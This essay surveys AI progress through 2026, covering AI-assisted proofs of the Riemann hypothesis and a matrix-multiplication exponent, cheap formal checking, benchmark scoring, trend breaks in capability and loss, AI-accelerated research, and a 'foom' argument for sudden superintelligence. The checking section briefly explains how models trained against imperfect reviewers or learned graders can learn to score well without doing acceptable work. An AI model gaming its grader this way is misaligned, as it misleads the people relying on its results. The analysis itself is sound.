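The zeta function is ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … for s greater than 1, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its zeros, except those at the negative even numbers, have real part 1/2. The zeros determine how much the number of primes up to x can differ from a standard estimate. If Riemann was right, the difference is at most a constant times √x·log x.

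In August 2026, Anthropic reported that someone had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude did not prove it, but raised the share of zeros known to satisfy it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Three months later, Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis, along with a generalisation.

A person contributed much more of the mathematics here than in the Navier–Stokes proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account. Mathematicians already had Stepanov's proof of a similar statement about function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. It uses multiplicity, meaning that a function can vanish several times over at one point. Multiplicity is hard to imitate with whole numbers because it would mean something like differentiating them. Alpöge had combined two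 ideas in a simplified setting and steered the work towards the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then worked out how to imitate multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry one kind of highly symmetric function to another. Its proposal to use a chain of length √X for a sum of length X was one of "tens" of steps that astonished Alpöge. His timeline runs from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to the generalised proof on 16 November.

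The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that reviewers used separately written tools to confirm that it proves the right statement, rebuilt it independently and ran it through several checking programs. Williams points out that the proof could be wrong only if all those programs had unnoticed bugs (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

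The safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, says that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the result to watch for. Sceptics could reasonably have suspected that AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to be easy for it, but that explanation is therefore much less plausible for this success than for the earlier ones.

### An exponent of 9/4

The schoolbook method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) takes about n³ arithmetic operations. Researchers have spent more than fifty years trying to find the smallest exponent ω for which about n^ω operations are enough. For large matrices, doubling n multiplies the work by 8 with the schoolbook method, by about 5.2 with the best exponent known before 2026, and by 4 if ω is 2, as a long-standing conjecture held.

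OpenAI has released an AI-generated proof that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is exactly 9/4, which means that doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8. The faster algorithm came in October, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) soon gave an outside account of it. The proof that no algorithm can achieve a lower exponent followed on 24 November in a 111-page paper. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes that paper. A Lean formalisation covers part of the proof, including the exponent.

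### Do these results go beyond recombination?

The old criticism that language models only recombine existing material is trivially true in one sense, because any formal proof combines known rules of inference, and human mathematicians also build on what they have read. The criticism describes a limit of language models only if "recombination" excludes something that people can do.

If it means staying close to arguments in the training data, the 2026 results refute it. The matrix result is particularly hard to explain as imitation, because the consensus in the literature was wrong, and a system that reproduced it would have tried to get the exponent down to 2.

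If it means working with concepts that people have already invented, the criticism may still be right. The Riemann proof builds on Stepanov's method and uses existing theory throughout. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős on distances between points. The mathematician Tim Gowers made a similar observation about that result, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes him as writing that the model used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". He still thought that no person should get credit for the solution.

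Terence Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. From Alpöge's description, the proof seems to use a new connection. Williams says the proof is still too long and rough to judge how much of it is new. But finding a connection that people had missed for 167 years goes well beyond what most critics meant by recombining data.

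### Questions, concepts and understanding

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts that AI is starting to automate proof, but sees "very little evidence" that it can ask powerful questions or discover profound new fields. All three problems above are consistent with his view, since people had posed them decades earlier and already considered them important. The official description of the Navier–Stokes problem even listed the four statements worth trying to prove.

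Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that a system can achieve a great deal without being able to ask powerful questions or find new fields, since AI solved a Millennium problem without those abilities. Patel also agrees with much of Ord's view of mathematics itself, in which inventing group theory mattered more than settling any one conjecture about points and distances.

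Both are right, but about different claims. Patel's reply supports the weaker claim by showing that even the hardest stated theorems can be proved without a talent for asking questions. It doesn't support the strong claim, because asking good questions is part of the intellectual work people do. Ord's evidence is also weak, because companies have mostly asked the models for proofs, and a good question can take years to show its worth.

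Elliptic curves give the critics a more specific case. On these curves, which have equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b, mathematicians look for points whose coordinates are both fractions. Given a few such points, a simple geometric rule produces more. A curve's rank is the smallest number of starting points the rule needs to produce all the others, not counting starting points that produce only finitely many. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. But the searches relied on a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Quanta Magazine's November report, *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, treats the episode as evidence of what AI still cannot do.

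The example is useful because a record curve is easy to check once found. Easy checking therefore helps a search but does not guarantee a new idea. The example is weak evidence of a lasting limit, because three months is a short time and models produced new methods for other problems in that time.

Critics also object that the new proofs explain too little. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. Experts told Quanta that Alpöge's outline made no sense to them. Kevin Buzzard, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The theorem is just as certain if proof is defined to require insight, but explaining proofs is another job that AI has left largely to people. For example, two mathematicians at Anthropic wrote the concise version of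 Claude's August result on the zeta function, and Shpilka wrote his account of OpenAI's matrix algorithm.

Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for digesting it. He thinks the most valuable stage is finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof". If models could turn 17 million lines into an argument that specialists could learn from, that would be better evidence for the strong claim than another solved conjecture. Specialists would have to judge the result, however, because Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether it is illuminating.

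### Why cheap checking matters so much

Suppose each attempt at a problem has one chance in a thousand of being right. In 10,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or over 99.99%. But someone still has to find the right attempt among thousands of wrong ones. Let q be the share of attempts that are right and w the share of wrong attempts that the checker accepts by mistake. If the checker accepts every right attempt, the chance that an accepted one is right is

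q / (q + (1 − q)·w)

| Wrong attempts accepted | Chance that an accepted attempt is right |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% |

Even if a reviewer catches 99% of wrong answers, over 90% of the answers the reviewer accepts here would be wrong, because right answers are so rare. If half the attempts were right, 99% of the answers the same reviewer accepted would be right.

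The same arithmetic applies to training. Reinforcement learning makes accepted attempts more likely, so training with the 99% reviewer would mostly reinforce mistakes. It would also favour the kinds of mistake the reviewer tends to miss, which would raise the reviewer's error rate. With a reliable checker, a company can let a model make millions of attempts at problems it rarely solves and learn from the few successes.

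Checking also stops errors from compounding. Without it, agents would need an error rate below one in 24 million lines to have an even chance of writing 17 million lines without a mistake. When Lean checks each step, agents can build on one another's results without inheriting their mistakes. In August, Claude agents worked this way to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. People supplied the one-line statement of the theorem and occasional comments on priorities, but no mathematics.

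Lean verifies that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to check that the statement is the one they care about. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already contained a vetted formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody has written a comparable definition of a good podcast episode. Cindy Wu, a reader whose criticism Patel discusses, argues that turning vague aims into measures that a model cannot game is most of the work of building general AI.

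### Judging experiments and code

For *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended tasks in AI research. The model chose which experiments to run and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent did the programming, so the test measured judgement more than skill at writing code. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, and Opus 5.5 used computing power in its experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

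This is strong evidence against the view that models can only grind through attempts, because the test penalises the computing power that grinding uses. But the researchers chose the tasks, and the tasks had results they could measure. TasteVal therefore tests judgement about how to reach a goal, which is only part of what people mean by research taste. Choosing a goal is closer to the ability that Ord finds missing.

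A change to a program can pass every test and still be unwelcome because, say, it duplicates existing code or is hard for the next programmer to follow. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, applies a stricter check by grading AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. A model that fails this standard about half the time needs a reviewer. Maintainers also review and reject human programmers' work, so this is less of a drawback than it may seem.

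### Agents in paid work

The most detailed figures on agents doing real work come from the AI companies. Patel reports that the top tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day in early summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic estimated that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The evaluator METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI.

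These are large changes in real workplaces, but some of the measures are stronger evidence than others. Spending shows that researchers find agents worth using, or that their employer wants them to use agents, but it is weak evidence of the quality of their work. Anthropic's estimate depends on what counts as leading a task. METR's finding is the most informative because it comes from an outside evaluator and concerns the rate of progress, though it covers only well-scoped tasks. AI companies are also unusually favourable places for agents, because much of their work is code or experiments with numerical results and their staff know the models especially well.

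Workers elsewhere report less. A reader who uses AI every day in an ordinary job told Patel that "this is not what I am seeing at all". One reader's experience is weak evidence by itself, but Patel largely agrees. He thinks AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and notes that well-scoped programming is a small part of an IT sector that he puts at 1% of the economy.

### Is the gap narrowing?

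Models are improving at work with weaker checks. TasteVal measured rapid progress in choosing experiments, and Patel considers GPT-6 far better than GPT-3 at practically everything. But the gap between checkable and uncheckable work has probably widened, although no common scale exists for comparing them. In the year after AlphaEvolve's small improvements, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, and nothing comparable happened in video editing.

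The gap could close if skills learned on checkable tasks transfer to other work. Patel points out that developers first refined reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and that the models then became useful in many other fields. If training on checkable tasks teaches general habits, such as testing an idea before relying on it, more of it should keep improving work that nobody can score automatically. Williams takes seriously the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

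The other route is to build better checks. A company can collect maintainers' decisions, train a model to predict them and use that model as a grader. This extends reinforcement learning to more kinds of work, at the risk that models learn to score well with the grader without doing work the maintainer would accept. It should work soonest where people can judge results quickly and reliably. A client can judge an edited video in minutes, while the value of a new field of mathematics may take decades to become clear, so video editing provides much more feedback to learn from.

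## Has progress come in jumps? Definitions, measures and the record

People use "jump" for several different patterns, and the same progress can look sudden on one measure and steady on another. The move from AlphaEvolve's small improvements to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis looks like a jump, and so does the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores.

### Jumps measured in years

One way to compare jumps comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a search through the history of technology that the research group kept updating until 2020. AI Impacts defines a discontinuity, or step change, as abrupt progress far above what the earlier trend implied. Its size is the number of years by which the progress came early:

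d = (y₁ − y₀)/r − (t₁ − t₀)

Here a record rises by r a year until it reaches y₀ at time t₀, then rises to y₁ by time t₁. Suppose a record had been gaining 2 units a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is at least 10 years, large if it is at least 100, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to rule out the new point as a plausible continuation.

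In a trend break, the slope changes and stays changed. If the record in the example had started gaining 20 units a year, it would also have reached 800, but after ten years and without a jump.

A threshold effect occurs when steady progress affects a measure only after reaching a certain level. Aeroplanes improved gradually from 1903, but they could not set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. When a converted bomber did so in 1919, the speed at which a military payload could cross rose by the equivalent of 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

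A new method can also continue the old trend. Optical fibre replaced copper in transatlantic cables in the 1980s, but AI Impacts found no jump in the cables' total bandwidth equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that caused a large, robust discontinuity in at least one of them. These are some of its measurements:

| Development | Measure | Discontinuity |
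|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 years |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 years |
| Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, 1956 | Airspeed record | 19 years |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Errors in labelling images | None above 10 years |
| Chess programs, 1984–2018 | Rating of the best program | None above 10 years |

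About a third of the trends contained a large, robust discontinuity, but the researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain one, so the share for technology in general is probably lower. Narrow measures jumped more often. Features of products, such as the size of ships, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend, while measures of how well a product did its main job had 0.3. Nuclear weapons, for example, did not clearly improve explosive energy per dollar. By analogy, a leap on one AI test is weak evidence of a leap in overall usefulness.

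Jumps sometimes marked the start of faster progress. The record superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it.

The two AI trends showed no jump, but they are poor evidence that AI progress cannot come in jumps. AlexNet, the network that made deep learning dominant in image recognition, could be compared with only two earlier years of contest results. Measuring jumps in years of progress also means that a fast-moving field needs a larger jump to qualify, so if a quantity doubles every year, a ten-year discontinuity requires about a thousandfold increase.

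### Emergent abilities and how tests award marks

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Extrapolating from the smaller models' performance would not predict such an ability. In the GPT-3 family, for example, arithmetic scores stayed near zero until the models reached about 13 billion parameters, then climbed steeply.

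Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that all-or-nothing scoring creates many of these jumps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns a mark only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it earns the mark with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Fully correct answers |
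|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

If a long answer counts only when every token is right, a model whose accuracy per token rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.99 will seem to learn nothing for a long time and then learn almost everything. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, the curves became much smoother. They also made abilities seem to emerge suddenly in image networks by scoring them harshly enough.

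This explains the shape of many curves, but the jumps still matter. A program with one wrong character may not run, so its user cares whether the whole program is correct. The explanation matters more for forecasting, because someone who tracks accuracy per token can anticipate the jump.

The choice of scoring method may not explain every apparent jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a particular value, even when scoring was continuous.

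The dispute is about how performance changes with model size, not over time. A steep rise with size produces a jump in the historical record only if companies increase model size through that range quickly.

### The same arithmetic for ARC-AGI-3

A player in ARC-AGI-3 reaches later levels only by finishing earlier ones, and the later levels carry more weight. Suppose a model has the same chance p of finishing each level of a five-level game, and matches the human baseline whenever it does. Its expected score is

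(p + 2p² + 3p³ + 4p⁴ + 5p⁵) / 15

This gives 2% when p is 0.2, 12% when p is 0.5, 69% when p is 0.9 and 96% when p is 0.99. The test also squares the model's efficiency. If a model with a p of 0.5 needs twice as many actions as the baseline, its score falls from 12% to 3%. Moderate gains in reliability and efficiency can therefore multiply the score many times.

The scoring and the change of set-up both exaggerate the change in ability behind OpenAI's rise between July and September 2026. But the scoring cannot account for the whole rise, because GPT-6 Astra also needed only about half as many actions as the human baseline, and a count of actions does not depend on a threshold.

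AI Impacts' formula cannot express this rise as a meaningful number of years, because the test was only months old and the first scores were close to zero. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats starts from zero separately, because otherwise the first scooter of a new brand would count as infinitely many years of progress.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

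An index of many tests depends less on the quirks of any one of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index places models and tests on a common scale, with a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It assumes that a model's expected score on a test is

σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

θ is the model's ability, b is the test's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. The fitting procedure chooses the values that best match all the known results. Epoch AI sets the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

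Epoch AI found that the best score rose by 6 points a year among models without reasoning, and by 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. One of them, o1-mini, scored 136.6, less than three months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130. At 6 points a year, that gain would have taken 1.1 years, so it came about 0.9 years early.

GPT-4o and o3 show a larger difference. The scores quoted near the start, 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, come from Lorica, while Epoch AI's table has 129 and 147. At the earlier rate of progress, the gap in the table would have taken three years to close, but OpenAI released o3 11 months after GPT-4o. o3 therefore came about two years early, although the two models had roughly the same pretraining loss. AI Impacts would not count this as even a moderate discontinuity, but two years is a long time in this field.

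In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested whether the trend had broken. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data on each of four measures and checked how well they predicted the later data. On three measures, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best. Epoch AI interprets these lines as a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data do not clearly distinguish a sudden break from a gradual speed-up. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the break to April 2024, before any of the reasoning models came out.

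The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without tools, and companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on those conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break in the trend would be hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of mathematics and programming, where results are easy to check, so they are good evidence of faster progress on that kind of work but weaker evidence about other kinds.

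The index is also limited because its unit comes from the assumed curve. Assuming a different curve could make the same test results bend more or less sharply.

### Time horizons

METR uses a unit that is easier to understand, the time a person needs to complete a task. It times people on a large set of tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model has a given chance of success, usually 50%. The model may take much less time than a person.

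METR originally estimated that this time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports that it doubled about every 3.5 months among models from 2024 and 2025, or grew roughly tenfold a year.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more trustworthy than its estimates of the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every reanalysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the doubling time. The doubling time would be wrong if METR had given its harder tasks to faster people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

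One commenter in *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a discussion from around the release of GPT-5, suggested that the speed-up would be temporary because companies had been using far less computation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, and were quickly closing the gap. Once they had closed it, progress would return to the old pace, less than a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Progress had not returned to that pace by mid-2026. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose by 12.5 points, or about 15 points a year.

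Horizons also appear much longer on tests than in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares test horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. Extrapolating from the test results gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compared the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. The comparison is rough, because Naam inferred the test horizons from Epoch AI's index and some of the real tasks may have been impossible, but these problems probably don't explain the whole gap.

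METR has tried to narrow the gap by including longer and more open-ended tasks in its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents the new results. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the exponential trend continued for some abilities, but that METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful.

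### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The sharpest change of trend in the record is in pretraining loss. In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. On those lines, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and about 17% a year afterwards.

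At the new rate, the loss falls by 0.117 in nine months. That is more than it fell in the four years from 2022 to 2025, and at the old rate it would take over five years. The gain came over several models, so this is a trend break rather than a single jump. The exact ratio between the new and old rates is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times faster, depending on how one fits the trend.

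Ordinary scaling would not produce such a bend. Under the scaling law L = L0 + a·C^(−b), the loss changes over time at the rate

dL/dt = −b·g·(L − L0)

where g is the growth rate of the logarithm of C. If C also counts better algorithms as extra computation, it measures what researchers call effective computation. With steady growth, the loss should fall more slowly as it nears the floor L0. To make it fall seven times as fast from the same point, g must be about seven times as large, unless the exponent b improves too.

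How surprising that is depends on the old growth rate. If OpenAI's effective computation had been growing fourfold a year, it would have to grow nearly 19,000-fold a year to match the new rate. If it had been growing by only 50% a year, it would have to grow about 18-fold a year.

The explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) relies on such a slow start. By this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the base model that arrived around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. In gw's view, OpenAI could then fix its problems, apply the accumulated improvements and use computing power it had been unable to exploit. gw does not claim to have proved this, but considers it the leading explanation.

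A backlog can be used only once, so gw's account implies that the loss will soon fall more slowly again, and that a company without a backlog should show a smaller break. Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December 2026, allows a first comparison. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling before then. This fits the backlog account fairly well, but if Anthropic's acceleration is real, some of it needs another explanation. The two companies used different test data, so their curves are not directly comparable.

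The choice of test data could also have exaggerated OpenAI's break. If OpenAI had trained its newer models on more code in the style of its own software, they would predict that code better without having improved as much elsewhere.

### Why the indices did not bend with the loss

Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's capability index shows a break in early 2026. METR researchers proposed an explanation in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll describes. They suggested that models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more before they answer. The second ability can raise test scores while the pretraining loss hardly changes, and both indices let models write at length.

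As a made-up example, suppose the index rose by 14 points in 2025, with 12 coming from better use of written reasoning and 2 from lower loss. If better use of written reasoning contributed 4 points in 2026 and lower loss contributed 10, the loss curve would bend sharply, but the index would still rise by 14 points.

Past results support part of this explanation. Kaplan wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly raised the capability scores of Anthropic's models but barely changed their loss, and GPT-4o and o3 show the same pattern at OpenAI. But the explanation also requires one source of progress to slow down by about as much as the other sped up, which would be a coincidence unless OpenAI had moved people and computing power from one to the other. METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its full reports.

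### What sped up progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main evidence that AI itself has caused a trend break. It found that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Anthropic gave METR's staff internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let them interview employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI) gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times for the speed-up, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

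Outsiders cannot check how much of the speed-up AI caused. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The speed-up itself is easier to confirm. In Epoch AI's table, Anthropic's models gained about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and about 22 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Both rates depend on which models are chosen as endpoints, and Fable belongs to a larger class of model than Anthropic had offered before.

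Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single step up at Claude Mythos, with no other change in pace, but the unreleased models in METR's chart rule that out. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws the chart and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. On that reading, a bigger model caused part of the gain that we would credit to better research if we fitted a single faster trend.

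*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running collection of short posts, gives a different explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credits coding agents with the earlier speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning could explain both speed-ups, without a separate cause for Anthropic's, if Anthropic adopted it later than OpenAI.

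This explanation is simple, but it doesn't fully account for the timing. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, months before the company's trend steepened. For the explanation to hold, the steepening would have to come from a later increase in the scale of the training rather than from the technique itself.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds that Anthropic's training computation did not start growing faster, so extra computing power cannot be the cause. Davidson also notes that METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, though Anthropic redacted the details. That is also when nostalgebraist's explanation would apply, so both causes may have contributed.

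If reinforcement learning caused a one-off increase in the pace of Anthropic's progress, that progress should continue at its new, steady pace. If AI's research work caused the increase, the pace should keep rising as the models improve, and other companies with equally good agents should speed up too.

### How new methods gain with scale

Research on past progress shows why even an important new method may not produce a visible jump. An influential estimate held that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of that gain by removing innovations from small models one at a time. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a factor of ten, and others in the literature for less than a further factor of ten.

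Most of the missing gain came from switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, a change whose benefit grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two have different scaling exponents. Suppose two designs perform equally at some small amount of computation, defined as one unit, and the new design's exponent is 1.2 times the old one's. The old design then needs C^1.2 units to match the new one at C units, so the new design is about 16 times as efficient at a million units and 250 times as efficient at a trillion.

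On this account, the transformer's advantage would have grown over years of scaling after its invention in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues could explain a total gain of 6,930 times. That leaves a factor of about three unexplained, which may include better data or errors in the original estimate. Their work covers pretraining up to 2023 and not the later gains from reinforcement learning.

The result makes it harder to separate better algorithms from more computing power, because an algorithm's value depends on how much computing power its users have. Davidson points out that if much algorithmic progress works this way, it could slow considerably once companies can no longer enlarge their training runs.

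## The case for a missing algorithm and an abrupt arrival

The transformer's advantage grew over years of scaling, so its arrival did not produce a sudden leap. Steven Byrnes expects the next important algorithm to behave very differently. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that an undiscovered way of learning could take AI from unimpressive to superintelligent in two years or less. By superintelligence he means a system that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. "Foom" is slang for a sudden explosion in ability. His argument has four premises:

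1. The human brain runs a comparatively simple learning algorithm, which accounts for most of human intelligence.
2. Language models do not run this algorithm, and no further training or scaffolding will make up for its absence.
3. Somebody will find the algorithm, probably in 5 to 25 years.
4. Once it does anything impressive, a small team could quickly reach superintelligence with modest computing power.

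### The brain as an existence proof

Byrnes bases his case for a simple algorithm on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. He thinks they all run much the same learning procedure and start with random connections. With this one design, people learn to see, speak and move, and they have invented farming, computers and rockets, for which evolution could not have prepared them. The instructions for building the cortex must fit in the genome, and they changed little after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated.

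The brain proves that a physical system can learn this way, but not that the method is simple. A genome of just under a gigabyte could hold a program far longer than the code that trains a language model. Ryan Greenblatt replied to Byrnes that the brain looks much more complicated than a language model. He added that although a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, developing them took many years.

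It is also unclear how far the brain's algorithm differs from what researchers already have. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so nobody can show that its algorithm is still undiscovered. Byrnes points out that dozens of theories of the cortex contradict one another, and that a correct and complete theory would let programmers build a simulation with all the cortex's abilities. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader quotes Beren Millidge's view that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Another, who has modelled deeper parts of the brain, suspects that the cortex does roughly what transformers do and that the missing part lies elsewhere. If so, developers might only need to add something to a language model.

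### Why Byrnes thinks imitation has a ceiling

Byrnes believes that language models will never, for example, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He does not defend this belief in the essay. He comes closest when he argues that language models get almost all their power from imitating human text, which lets them become capable quickly but leaves them near the limit of what people already know.

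He contrasts them with children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language and created a new sign language. A language model trained without any grammatical text would not start producing grammar. One commenter answered with a 2017 experiment by Mordatch and Abbeel, in which groups of artificial agents developed a simple language. Neural networks can therefore invent language when communication is useful, so the children's achievement is evidence against training by imitation but not against neural networks.

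Reinforcement learning also goes beyond imitation, since it rewards success. Byrnes replied in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (July 2026) that reinforcement learning contributes surprisingly little information. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains that pretraining teaches the model something at every token, whereas reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may reveal one bit, right or wrong, after thousands or even millions of tokens. Byrnes estimates that reinforcement learning could take half the computation and supply only 0.01% of the information.

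He also compares the two stages by how much each raises the probability p of completing a task:

bits = log₂(p after / p before)

In his invented example, a random network has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, pretraining raises it to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. Pretraining then contributes 322 bits and reinforcement learning contributes 10.

Bits are a poor measure of importance, however. Byrnes accepts that a model that succeeds 90% of the time is useful and one that succeeds 0.1% of the time usually is not. The difference is larger on long tasks. If a base model gets each of 20 steps right 10% of the time, it will almost never finish, but at 95% per step it will finish 36% of the time. Byrnes doubts that this counts as a genuinely new solution, because the model could already take every step. By that standard, a system could prove a famous conjecture without gaining a new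 ability, so the distinction is not much use for judging what models can achieve.

As further evidence, Byrnes notes that models' written reasoning remains mostly readable, although reinforcement learning usually doesn't reward readability. He also cites a study in which base models could generally solve the same problems as their reinforcement-trained versions if they had up to about 1,000 attempts, but he warns that it is old and did not test the best models.

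His strongest contrast was with AlphaZero, which taught itself go and surpassed centuries of human knowledge in 72 hours of training. He argued that language models instead absorb human mathematics and extend it slightly, so mathematicians can quickly understand the results using concepts they already have. The Riemann proof four months later only partly fits this description, because it builds on existing theory but experts could not make sense of the outline.

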